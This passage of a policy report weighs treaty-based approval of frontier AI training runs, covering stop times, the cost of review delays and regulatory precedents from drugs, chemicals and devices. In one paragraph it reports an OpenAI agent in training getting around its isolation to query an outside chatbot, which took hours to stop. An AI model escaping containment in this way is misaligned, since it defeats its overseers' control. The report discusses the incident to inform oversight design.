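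Whoever signs the licences would also gain power over everything else the chips do. If both the United States and China had to sign, either could shut down the other's commercial AI services by refusing to sign. Scher and colleagues mention such a system only as an option for making withdrawal from the treaty harder, and leave it out of their draft. A thief who stole the signing key could license any run.

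### How fast a run can stop

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers the company's controls from training to release. One is a central system that stops the output of models in research within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The system acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If the central system fails, output from frontier models also stops.

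This control should halt reinforcement learning, which needs the model's output. Pre-training does not depend on output in the same way, so the developer may have to stop it separately. In 35 seconds, 20,000 H100s at half speed perform about 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far below any proposed threshold.

Noticing a problem and deciding to act usually take longer. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the company's monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. In that time the 20,000 chips would perform about 9 × 10²² FLOP, nearly all that the MIRI draft allows for further training of an older model.

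OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. In August it had halted reinforcement learning on its newest model for two weeks and held back its largest planned run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the company's added urgency about safeguards to the break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI made each of these decisions itself. Under a treaty, an order from an inspector or a foreign government would have to reach the person who can carry it out.

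The MIRI draft's procedure for disputes is too slow to stop a run before it passes the 10²⁴ FLOP cap. A country accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain, but the 20,000 chips pass the cap in 28 hours. Scher and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s would pass it in less than three. Aguirre suggests letting a judge order a halt to training that endangers the public, which could be quicker where courts hear urgent cases the same day. A treaty could make the halt quicker still by letting an inspector at the data centre stop an unapproved run immediately. The developer could then contest the order while its checkpoint stays sealed on site.

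## What waiting costs a developer

The more a company stands to lose by waiting, the more reason it has to start a run early or hide it. But a 30-day review may set the company back by less than 30 days, because it may still be preparing the run for part of that time and its chips can do other work for the rest. It still loses the value of any idle chips, some ground to its competitors, and a reliable start date to plan around.

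### Which days count

A developer loses time only after the date on which it would otherwise have started:

wait = review time − filing lead

The filing lead is the time between the application and the planned start. If the lead is longer than the review, the wait is zero. The company with 20,000 H100s applied on 1 February for a start on 1 March and got its answer on 10 April. The review took 68 days, but 28 of them passed before the planned start, so the wait was 40 days.

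How long a developer waits depends mostly on how finished a plan the reviewers demand. In Erben and colleagues' timetable, a developer works out its architecture one to three months before training but settles the final configuration only in the last two weeks. A 30-day review can end before the chips are ready if reviewers accept the architecture, but if they insist on the final configuration, at least 16 of the 30 days fall after the planned start. Both MIRI-related drafts require all the training code, which is closer to requiring the final configuration. Reviewers could shorten the wait by examining the plan early and checking only the changes at the end. If that last check took five days and the developer settled its configuration a week before the planned start, there would be no wait.

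A developer that builds a data centre for a particular run has plenty of time to file, because it could apply during construction and have its answer before the first chips arrived. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI of around four months for the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far and twelve months for the fastest planned for a gigawatt site. A company whose chips have just finished another run has no construction period in which to apply.

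Notification can also delay a run if the treaty sets a minimum notice period. If the treaty requires 42 days' notice and the developer settles the configuration 14 days before the planned start, the run would start 28 days late, unless the treaty lets the developer file a rough configuration and correct it later.

### The price of idle chips

For each day of waiting, the company loses whatever its chips would have been worth, less anything it recovers by giving them other work:

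idle cost = days of waiting × 24 × number of chips × price per chip-hour × (1 − share redeployed)

If 100,000 H100s at $2 an hour do nothing, the company loses $4.8 million a day, or $144 million in 30 days.

Two dollars is on the low side for 2026. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Companies that rent by the hour often pay more. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026), a guide on the website of the chip marketplace Akash, gives a range of about $2 to $12 and cites a market median near $3.39. Amazon charges $5.97 for prepaid blocks of capacity, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025).

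Price trackers disagree even about whether prices are rising or falling. Three months after the jump that SemiAnalysis described, GPUPriceBook's *Cheapest H100 rental in 2026* (2026) said that renting an H100 had never been cheaper, with offers at about $1.90 an hour. But it compared the cheapest hourly offers, while a large training run needs thousands of linked chips for months, usually under contract.

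The table shows the cost of a 30-day wait for 100,000 H100s at several prices.

| Price per chip-hour | No other work | Half the value recovered | 90% recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $144 million | $72 million | $14 million |
| $2.35 | $169 million | $85 million | $17 million |
| $3.39 | $244 million | $122 million | $24 million |
| $5.97 | $430 million | $215 million | $43 million |

A buyer of 100,000 chips would negotiate a better price than those in the last two rows, so the calculations below use $2.35. A company that owns its chips pays no rent, but it loses what they could have earned. Switching the chips off saves little, because an H100 draws up to 700 watts, and at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its own electricity costs 7 cents an hour.

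### Other work for the chips

In the table, the share of chips redeployed makes more difference than the price. In 2026 a developer with popular products should be able to redeploy most of its chips. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because its Astra model was using so much computing capacity. Earlier in the year, SemiAnalysis found that on-demand chips of every type had sold out and that customers who had them would not give them up. In such a market, a developer could use chips reserved for a delayed run to answer users' questions, or rent them to another company.

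Chips put to other work during the wait would still lose some of their value. A training cluster has expensive fast links between its chips, which matter much less when the chips serve separate users. Engineers need time to move the chips to other work and back again, and a rental contract may forbid subletting. If several large developers had to wait in the same month, they would all offer their spare chips, and the rental price would fall.

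### When the review outlasts the run

A 30-day review can last several times as long as the training run. Scher and colleagues estimate the cost of runs by assuming that chips work at half their peak speed with 8-bit numbers. An H100 processes these about twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers assumed in the 58-day example. At that rate, 1,000 H100s reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. On a cluster of that size, the book draft's 30-day review would therefore last more than twice as long as the largest run either draft permits.

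| Run | Chips | Length | Rent for the run | Rent for 30 idle days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (8-bit) | 16 | 7 days | $6,500 | $27,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (8-bit) | 1,000 | 12 days | $650,000 | $1.7 million |
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (16-bit) | 20,000 | 58 days | $65 million | $34 million |
| 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP (16-bit) | 100,000 | 6 months | $1 billion | $169 million |

Erben and colleagues found that large runs usually take two to six months, so the last row is at the long end of that range. For a run of that length, a 30-day wait with the chips fully idle adds about a sixth to both the schedule and the computing bill. If the company recovers half the chips' value during the wait, the bill rises by only about a twelfth.

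Rent is a minor problem for the smallest runs, since a well-funded lab could afford $27,000 and would probably find other work for the 16 chips. Slower research is the bigger loss, because scientists often design an experiment around the result of the previous one. A lab that completes a run of 10²² FLOP every week can do about fifty a year. If it had to wait 30 days after each result before starting the next run, it could do about ten. It could keep its chips busy by applying for several unrelated experiments at once, but each line of research would still move at about a fifth of its former speed.

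### Not knowing when the answer will come

An unpredictable review costs a developer more than a predictable one, even if both take the same time on average. Suppose a reviewer always takes 30 days. A developer that can file 30 days ahead books its chips for day 30 and loses nothing. Now suppose the reviewer takes ten days half the time and 50 days the other half. If the developer still books its chips for day 30, it has an even chance of leaving them idle for 20 days. The expected loss is ten idle days, which for 100,000 chips comes to $56 million. The developer could avoid the idle time by booking the chips for day 50, but it would always start 20 days later than under the predictable reviewer.

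Uncertainty also makes it harder to use the chips for something else. A company that knows its chips will be idle for 30 days can rent them out for that long, but one that may get its answer tomorrow can rent them out only if it can take them back at short notice. Narahari found that the price of such interruptible capacity can fall below $2 an hour.

The reviewers may also refuse. If there is a 10% chance of refusal, and the company would then need a month to find other work for its 100,000 chips, the expected loss from idle chips is another $17 million. A refusal would also waste some or all of the money spent on preparing the run. Lenders might charge more to finance a data centre if reviewers could block the work it was built to do.

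### A month out of a seven-month lead

A company can earn money from its chips while it waits, but it can't recover all the time it loses. Finke assumes that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues similarly estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A 30-day wait that applied only to American developers would use up about a seventh of the lead Finke assumes.

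Waits could add up. Belfield expects each leading company to do one or two frontier runs a year. A company whose two runs were each delayed by 30 days would lose 60 days a year. If it started seven months ahead of its Chinese competitors, it would lose that lead in about three and a half years, assuming they never had to wait and it made no progress while waiting.

The developer would almost certainly make some research progress while it waited. If the FLOP needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as estimated, 30 days of research cuts the requirement by about 9%. That shortens the 58-day run by five days, which makes up for part of the 30-day delay. But the developer can gain this time only if the reviewers let it change the training code after filing. If every change sent the application to the back of the queue, the developer would have to choose between starting even later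 and using a method that is a month out of date.

The leading American companies are probably much closer to one another in capability than to their Chinese rivals. A month's delay could therefore put one of them behind its American competitors while barely affecting the country's lead over China.

### When competitors wait too

A delay costs each company less if its competitors face the same one. Suppose company A expects to finish a new model three months before company B and to earn an extra $300 million a month until B catches up. If only A has to wait a month, its head start shrinks to two months and it loses $300 million. If both wait a month, A keeps its three-month head start and earns the same $900 million, but a month later. At an interest rate of 10% a year, the delay costs it about $7.5 million.

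A still pays the same for idle chips whether or not B is waiting, and may find it harder to rent them out if B is trying to rent out its own.

A developer that waits also loses ground to any competitor that escapes the rule. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China halted together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years, compared with the six months they give an American pause. Their halt might have to last for decades, so they want every country included. A treaty that only delays each run by a month might need to cover only the few countries with developers close to the frontier.

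### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 give some idea of how waiting affects a developer. The first began in late July and halted reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). Smaller runs and tests continued (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources to safety work.

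The effects lasted longer than the two weeks. OpenAI cleared each type of work separately before letting it resume, and on 18 August a significant number of types were still waiting to move to more secure systems. In a post that Kahn quotes, OpenAI's Micah Carroll said the company stopped all inference (any running of the models) for its most capable systems during the second pause, in September.

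OpenAI has not published a figure for what either pause cost. In August it wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, it described the September pause as coming "at a real competitive cost" (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). *People must remain in control of the future* proposes safety standards for the whole industry, so OpenAI had a reason to emphasise what it had lost by acting alone.

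The first pause did not delay OpenAI's next major release for long. The company described Astra as an upcoming model on 18 August and had launched it by 11 September. Outsiders can't tell how much earlier Astra would have launched without the pause, or which later model will be affected because OpenAI also held back its largest planned run.

A wait under a treaty would probably cost less per day than these pauses. OpenAI had to stop work without warning, and its engineers spent much of the time rebuilding systems, whereas an applicant would know that a review was coming. But unlike an applicant, OpenAI could choose what to stop and when to resume.

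OpenAI has given only one figure, which is that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing capacity as the inference it monitors. If that inference occupied 100,000 H100s, the monitoring would need another 20,000, at about $1.1 million a day. Running the monitoring for 150 days would cost as much as leaving the 100,000 chips idle for 30 days. If a treaty body made similar monitoring a condition of approval, it could cost a developer more than the wait for approval.

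Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, did not join the first pause. A few days before OpenAI announced it, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards were strong enough for it to continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, Siddiqui reports. Altman also said publicly that OpenAI's shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI developers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

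By the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were proposing that AI companies agree on a series of capability limits and pass each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. Constantin points out that they did not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. This is a serious gap, because a company that waits loses little ground only if its competitor is waiting too. An international body that received filings from both companies could assure each that the other was waiting, even if it had no power to refuse a run.

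### Who gains from delay

Slow approval most obviously helps developers outside the treaty, who can train while others wait. Developers whose runs stay just below the threshold can also train during the wait. With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a company planning a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would not need approval, and a slow review of larger runs would help it catch up.

Among the companies that do have to apply, delay favours those that already have customers. Suppose an established developer waiting for approval has 100,000 chips and recovers 90% of their value by using them to serve its customers. A 30-day wait costs it $17 million. A start-up with 10,000 chips and no product yet may recover nothing, and would then also lose $17 million, despite having a tenth of the hardware and probably much less money.

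Established companies also have lawyers and safety staff who can prepare an application. If preparing one cost $2 million whatever the size of the run, it would add 0.2% to the rent for the six-month run in the table but cost three times the rent for the 12-day run. Nobody knows the real figure, since no treaty body has processed an application. A shorter form for smaller runs would reduce the disadvantage.

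A company that has just released a model benefits if everyone's next training run has to wait, because its model stays the newest for longer. It might therefore defend a slow review process in the months after a launch, then complain about it when preparing its next model.

A government that reviews its rivals' applications may also gain from delay. Under the MIRI draft, a Chinese inspector could take three weeks longer than necessary over an American application without refusing it or giving a reason. If the run needed 1,000 chips and they sat idle, the delay would cost the American company about $1.2 million. If the same rule applied to a run on 100,000 chips, the delay would cost $118 million.

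## What happened in fields that used both designs

Nobody can measure how much delay a treaty body would cause, because no such body exists. But the United States has used comparable rules for decades. It once let companies proceed with medicines and new chemicals if the regulator did not object, and now requires the regulator to make a decision first. It reviews medical devices by two routes, one stricter than the other.

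### New medicines before and after 1962

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat that contained a poison used in antifreeze. The company had tested the medicine's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. An application took effect after 60 days unless the agency objected or postponed the date, so the system was a form of tacit approval.

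In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. Each time the 60-day deadline approached, the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, told the company that its evidence was incomplete, which restarted the clock. She was still doing so in November 1961, when doctors in Germany linked the drug to birth defects, and the company withdrew its application the following March. The deadline did not force a decision because the reviewer could restart it. Even for ordinary drugs, reviews in this period averaged about seven months.

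Thalidomide became the main argument for explicit approval, although the FDA had kept it off the market without that power. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, points out that the agency never rejected the drug and might eventually have approved it. It quotes two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who thought the stricter law that followed would not have stopped thalidomide either. The old law's clearest failure was that it let the company give the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on their patients during the review.

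In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a company could not sell a new drug until the FDA approved it. The company had to prove that the drug was effective as well as safe. The law also gave the FDA control over trials on people.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of what this change cost. He counted the "new chemical entities" (drugs with a single active chemical that nobody had marketed before) introduced each year before and after the change.

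| Average per year | 1951–1954 | 1955–1958 | 1959–1962 | 1963–1966 | 1967–1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 39 | 42 | 44 | 17 | 15 |
| Other new drugs | 303 | 352 | 239 | 120 | 69 |

The average number of new chemical entities fell from 42 a year to 16. Peltzman estimated how many drugs would have reached the market if the earlier pattern had continued, and attributed nearly all of the shortfall to the law. In his view, patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their drug spending.

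A 1977 essay in *Regulation*, a magazine now published by the Cato Institute, describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" that policymakers gave to such calculations. Some of their objections were sound. The number of new drugs peaked in the late 1950s and had already fallen before the law took effect. Drug research also became less productive in Britain, which did not yet have a comparable law, although the decline was steeper in the United States. This suggests that the law caused only part of the fall. Peltzman also counted a breakthrough the same as a minor variation, and FDA officials replied that the number of important new drugs had hardly changed.

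The FDA later reviewed medicines it had cleared between 1938 and 1962 and found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. This makes it hard to accept Peltzman's belief that the market had already punished companies for selling useless drugs.

The main difficulty in applying Peltzman's estimate to a treaty is that Congress changed several things at once. Companies had to run longer and more expensive trials as well as wait for approval. The switch from tacit to explicit approval may account for little of the fall in new drugs, because Kelsey had shown that a determined reviewer could already withhold approval indefinitely.

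The estimate is still a reminder that delay harms the people who would have used a product, as well as the developer, which loses competitive ground while its chips sit idle. Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. A slow review of a training run could likewise hold back a useful medical model without anyone knowing what they had missed.

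American drug law requires explicit approval only for the sale of a drug. To start testing a drug on people, a company files an application and may begin after 30 days unless the FDA orders a hold. The agency can also halt the trial later. Training a model is closer to the trial than to the sale, so the drug system could serve as a precedent for tacit approval of training, with a power to halt, followed by explicit approval of release. However, a drug trial normally starts with a few dozen volunteers after tests on animals, and stopping it ends their exposure. If inspectors stop a training run, the developer still has a checkpoint that someone could copy.

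### New chemicals before and after 2016

The change in chemicals law is a better test of the default, because for its first forty years the law did not require a finding on each new chemical, and the regulator usually made none. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical, and could then start production unless the agency had found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. The agency made a formal finding on only about 20% of submissions, according to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*.

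Since June 2016, a company may not start making a new chemical until the EPA has made a finding on its risks. The agency estimates that its workload increased about fivefold. Its budget for the work stayed roughly level for the next six years.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published the results in *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023). The same 90-day limit applies to ordinary chemicals and to new commercial microorganisms, such as genetically modified bacteria.

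| Year | Chemical reviews finished | Within 90 days | After more than 180 days | Microbe reviews finished | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 322 | 7% | 53% | 15 | 93% |
| 2018 | 207 | 3% | 89% | 40 | 73% |
| 2019 | 292 | 14% | 69% | 16 | 75% |
| 2020 | 237 | 8% | 70% | 13 | 92% |
| 2021 | 85 | 6% | 71% | 32 | 97% |

The EPA nevertheless told GAO that it did not believe it had missed the deadline. The law lets the agency extend a review by up to 90 days for good cause, but it must publish its reasons, and a company can challenge them in court. The agency had used this power only once. In almost every other case, the company "voluntarily" suspended the review period. After accounting for those suspensions, the agency found just 22 late decisions in six years, which it attributed to data entry errors.

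A company can refuse a suspension, but it may then get a hurried decision from a reviewer who still has doubts. The same could happen under a treaty with a firm deadline. The Brazilian company waiting for permission to train its model might agree to "pause" its application on day 29 rather than risk a refusal on day 30. Anyone judging the treaty body's speed should therefore count all the days from filing to decision, including any when the clock was stopped.

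A January 2026 draft bill from the House Energy and Commerce Committee, *To amend the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026), would cap these suspensions at 180 days. It would also require the head of the EPA to personally issue a written explanation whenever the agency missed a deadline.

The microbe figures are evidence that explicit approval need not be slow. The EPA had to make a finding on every microbe notice too, under the same law and deadline, and it finished most of them on time. The small caseload, at most 40 notices a year, may explain this, but microbes may also be easier to assess than chemicals. Either way, the requirement to make a finding can't by itself have made the chemical reviews late.

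The EPA blamed the delay on a lack of money and staff. In June 2022 its new chemicals division had two specialists in assessing risks to human health. Companies added to the delay by sending information late, which forced reviewers to repeat their work. GAO accepted that resources were short but also faulted the agency for not planning its hiring.

Ten years after the reform, the backlog remains. *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), by the American Chemistry Council, the industry's lobby group, counts 453 new chemicals under review in late May 2026. Of these, 416 had passed the 90-day deadline and 307 had waited for more than a year. *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, gives a broader total of 571 submissions on 1 June, down from 584 in January. Companies account for some of the delay. Of 427 full notices open in April 2025, EPA lists 136 as waiting for the company to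 send information or sign an order.

### What companies did under the new chemicals rule

The EPA rarely refuses a chemical outright. It finished 2,267 cases between the reform and April 2025:

| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed without restrictions | 777 | 34% |
| Allowed with restrictions | 1,001 | 44% |
| Barred, at least until the company supplied more information | 23 | 1% |
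| Withdrawn by the company | 466 | 21% |

A court later cancelled nine of the 23 orders that kept a product off the market. The power to refuse matters mostly because it lets the agency impose conditions, such as limits on how much of a chemical a company may make. Some of the companies that withdrew probably expected a bad result, while others will have changed their plans for commercial reasons. A treaty body that refused 1% of training runs could similarly influence many of the rest, for example by requiring better security before approving them.

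Companies also file fewer notices than they used to. The EPA received 450 valid notices in the 2017 fiscal year and 192 in 2024. This resembles the fall that Peltzman found in medicines, but again something else, in this case a higher filing fee, may also explain it. Most of the drop came in the 2019 fiscal year, just as the EPA raised its standard fee from $2,500 to $16,000.

In GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025), 16 of the 19 manufacturers interviewed reported delays, and six thought the process gave older chemicals an advantage over new ones. The sample was too small to represent the industry. Industry groups had earlier told GAO that new chemicals are usually safer than those they replace, and that slow reviews therefore leave people exposed to the older ones for longer. An environmental group answered that Congress wanted thorough reviews and that speed was the wrong measure.

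What should happen by default when the agency misses a review deadline is still in dispute. Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* reports that a Senate committee discussed a draft bill to speed up reviews in March 2026. Senator Alex Padilla worried that the bill would let chemicals through if an understaffed agency ran out of time. Michal Freedhoff, who ran the chemicals office under President Biden, compared that outcome to the 1976 law and testified that about a quarter of the agency's staff had left in the past year. Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm whose director of chemistry testified for an industry coalition, thinks only one of the draft's procedures would allow automatic entry to the market.

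### Two routes for medical devices

American law has two main review processes for medical devices. Most devices that need a review go through premarket notification, in which the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The riskiest devices, such as many heart valves and implanted defibrillators, need premarket approval, for which the company usually has to run clinical trials.

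The word "notification" is now misleading. The original 1976 law required a company to notify the FDA 90 days before it started selling a device. Since 1990, the company has also had to wait for the agency to agree that the device is equivalent. Both routes therefore require explicit approval and differ mainly in how much the company has to prove.

| | Premarket notification | Premarket approval |
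|---|---|---|
| What the company must show | Equivalence to a device already on sale | Safety and effectiveness |
| Reviewers' time, as the Supreme Court described it in 1996 | 20 hours | 1,200 hours |
| Standard fee in the year to September 2026 | $26,067 | $579,272 |
| Average spending on work linked to the FDA, in a 2010 survey of companies | $24 million | $75 million |

The FDA aims to decide on notifications an average of just under four months after filing, and on applications for approval between nine and ten months after filing. Companies in the 2010 survey, counting from their first contact with the agency, reported 31 months to clearance through notification and 54 months to approval. Josh Makower, an investor in device companies, led the survey, and firms with complaints may have been more likely to answer it.

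Two studies of recalls seem to contradict each other. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) examined 113 medical device recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered the most serious. About 71% involved devices from the notification route and 19% devices with premarket approval. This suggests that the lighter review lets dangerous products through.

Dubin and colleagues (2021) followed medical devices that the FDA had cleared or approved between 2008 and 2017. Companies recalled about 27% of those that went through premarket approval, the stricter review, and 11% of those that went through the notification route.

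Both results can be true. About 99% of the devices in the later study came through notification, so that route can produce most of the recalls even if each of its devices is less likely to be recalled. Neither study shows which review works better, because the FDA sends the most dangerous devices to premarket approval. A defect in a defibrillator can kill the patient, so its maker has to recall it, while a similar defect in an electric toothbrush might go unreported. A fair comparison would need similar devices that went through different routes.

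An AI treaty would create the same problem if it required only notice for small training runs and approval for large ones, because the larger models would probably be more dangerous under any rule. If after five years 2% of the approved models had caused serious incidents, compared with 0.1% of those that needed only notice, critics might conclude from that difference alone that approval had failed.

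The equivalence test has a weakness, because a device can qualify by resembling one that qualified in the same way. DePuy's all-metal ASR hip implant reached American patients through the notification route without a clinical trial. The company recalled it in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. If a treaty body approved each training run because it was only 10% larger than the last approved run, ten successive approvals would allow a run 2.6 times the size of the original. Comparing every run with a fixed baseline would prevent this.

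### A filing duty that works like a licence

China's rules for generative AI show how a duty to file can become a requirement for permission. Since 2023 a company has had to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Chinese law calls this a record filing and uses a different word for a licence.

In practice the company must first pass a security assessment. A 2024 technical standard requires it to put at least 1,000 test questions to its model and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. Officials can take down a service that has not completed the filing, and app stores must check for the filing before they list a product, according to Chambers and Partners' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). A company without a filing number would struggle to reach customers, whatever the law calls the procedure.

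By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed the national filing, 446 of them during that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports another 48 in January and February. The total reached 988 by 30 June, according to AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a company that helps foreign firms enter the Chinese market. These figures include only services that completed the process, so they don't measure how many companies failed, gave up or changed their models to pass.

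App stores enforce the Chinese rule much as data centre operators could enforce a notification treaty. If an operator may not supply chips until the developer shows a receipt from the treaty body, that body can delay a run by withholding the receipt. If the treaty is meant to require only notice, the body should therefore issue the receipt automatically when the developer files.

### A voluntary review in the United States

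President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that he had planned to sign a similar order on 21 May but decided against it because he feared it would harm American competitiveness. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the government originally wanted 90 days to review a model before release, and that the final order reduced this to 30.

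*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs several agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Much of the coverage describes the 30 days as running up to public release, but public release may come later.

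On paper, the executive order's review is weaker than most notification rules because developers can choose not to take part. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) also describes the review as optional. The order provides no power to refuse a release and no penalty for releasing a model without a review. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance".

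Companies still have reasons to treat the review as compulsory. The law firm Skadden's client advisory *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules. The order also leaves the agencies' other legal powers intact, so a company that declines the review could still face government action over its model.

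The government's suspension of Anthropic's Fable model gives that concern some basis. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the suspension as separate from the order and suggests that Congress consider how such measures affect companies' willingness to take part. The Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for American Progress go further and regard the voluntary programme as licensing in practice.

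The evidence shows only that the government can restrict a model and that companies have reason to cooperate before it does. A company could still test this informal pressure by refusing, but it would lack the published criteria, written reasons or appeal that a proper licensing law could provide. The Congressional Research Service also identifies the opposite risk, that the review could achieve too little if major developers stay out, the definition of a covered model is too narrow or 30 days is too short.

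The Chinese filing and the American review both concern the release of models, so a developer in either country can finish a training run of any size before these procedures apply. The two procedures are evidence of how a requirement to give notice can become a requirement to get approval, but not of how a regulator would judge a training run that has not started.

### Rival states and a few very large runs

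*Certified Safe* proposes a domestic system for the United States that requires explicit approval before training. A company planning a run above a large compute threshold would need a "Training Authorization". Its application would describe the model, the training timeline and how the company expected capabilities to progress. The regulator would verify the company's safety and security measures. During training, the company and the regulator would agree on requirements for the model's release and on experiments to test each one. The company would run those experiments on the finished model.

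The proposal copies much of this from the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. It cites only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. An airliner collided with an army helicopter near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, but the airliner's design was not to blame. The Boeing 737 MAX is a bigger problem for the comparison. The FAA certified it as a new version of an older aircraft, and two 737 MAXs crashed abroad in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

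*Certified Safe* gives several reasons why approval might suit frontier AI. Developers follow a fairly standard process, they know more about their models than the government does, and the models need protection from theft throughout development. The American evidence best supports another of its reasons, that only a few companies can afford the runs in question. If Belfield is right that regulators would receive five to twenty applications a year, their caseload would resemble that of the EPA's microbe reviews, most of which finished on time. But the MIRI draft's threshold could produce more than ten thousand applications a year, over twenty times the number of full notices that the EPA failed to keep up with.

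The success of drug and device regulators is harder to transfer to training runs, because they review products that already exist and can read trial results before deciding. A reviewer of a training run has only the developer's plans and forecasts. *Certified Safe* partly avoids this problem by leaving most of the proof until after training, but it still lists designing reliable experiments and writing requirements specific enough to test among the main obstacles. The FDA's record is therefore better evidence for approval before release than for approval before training.

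A treaty between rivals needs tighter limits on restarting the review clock than domestic regulators have had. Kelsey worked for a government that wanted safe medicines and had no competing drug to protect. If a Chinese inspector used the same method and found an American application incomplete every 59 days, the United States would have good reason to suspect the motive. American companies can also fight the EPA's delays by lobbying Congress or going to court, and a court did cancel nine of the agency's orders. Under the MIRI draft, an American company has no such remedy against a Chinese inspector.

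A notice requirement is also less likely to turn into an approval requirement between rival states than within one country. Chinese officials can remove an app from Chinese stores, and the American government can pressure an American developer, but neither has the same power over the other's companies. A treaty body that received only notices would have even less power, unless it also controlled something developers needed, such as access to chips. States that want a veto over each other's runs would probably have to write it into the treaty.
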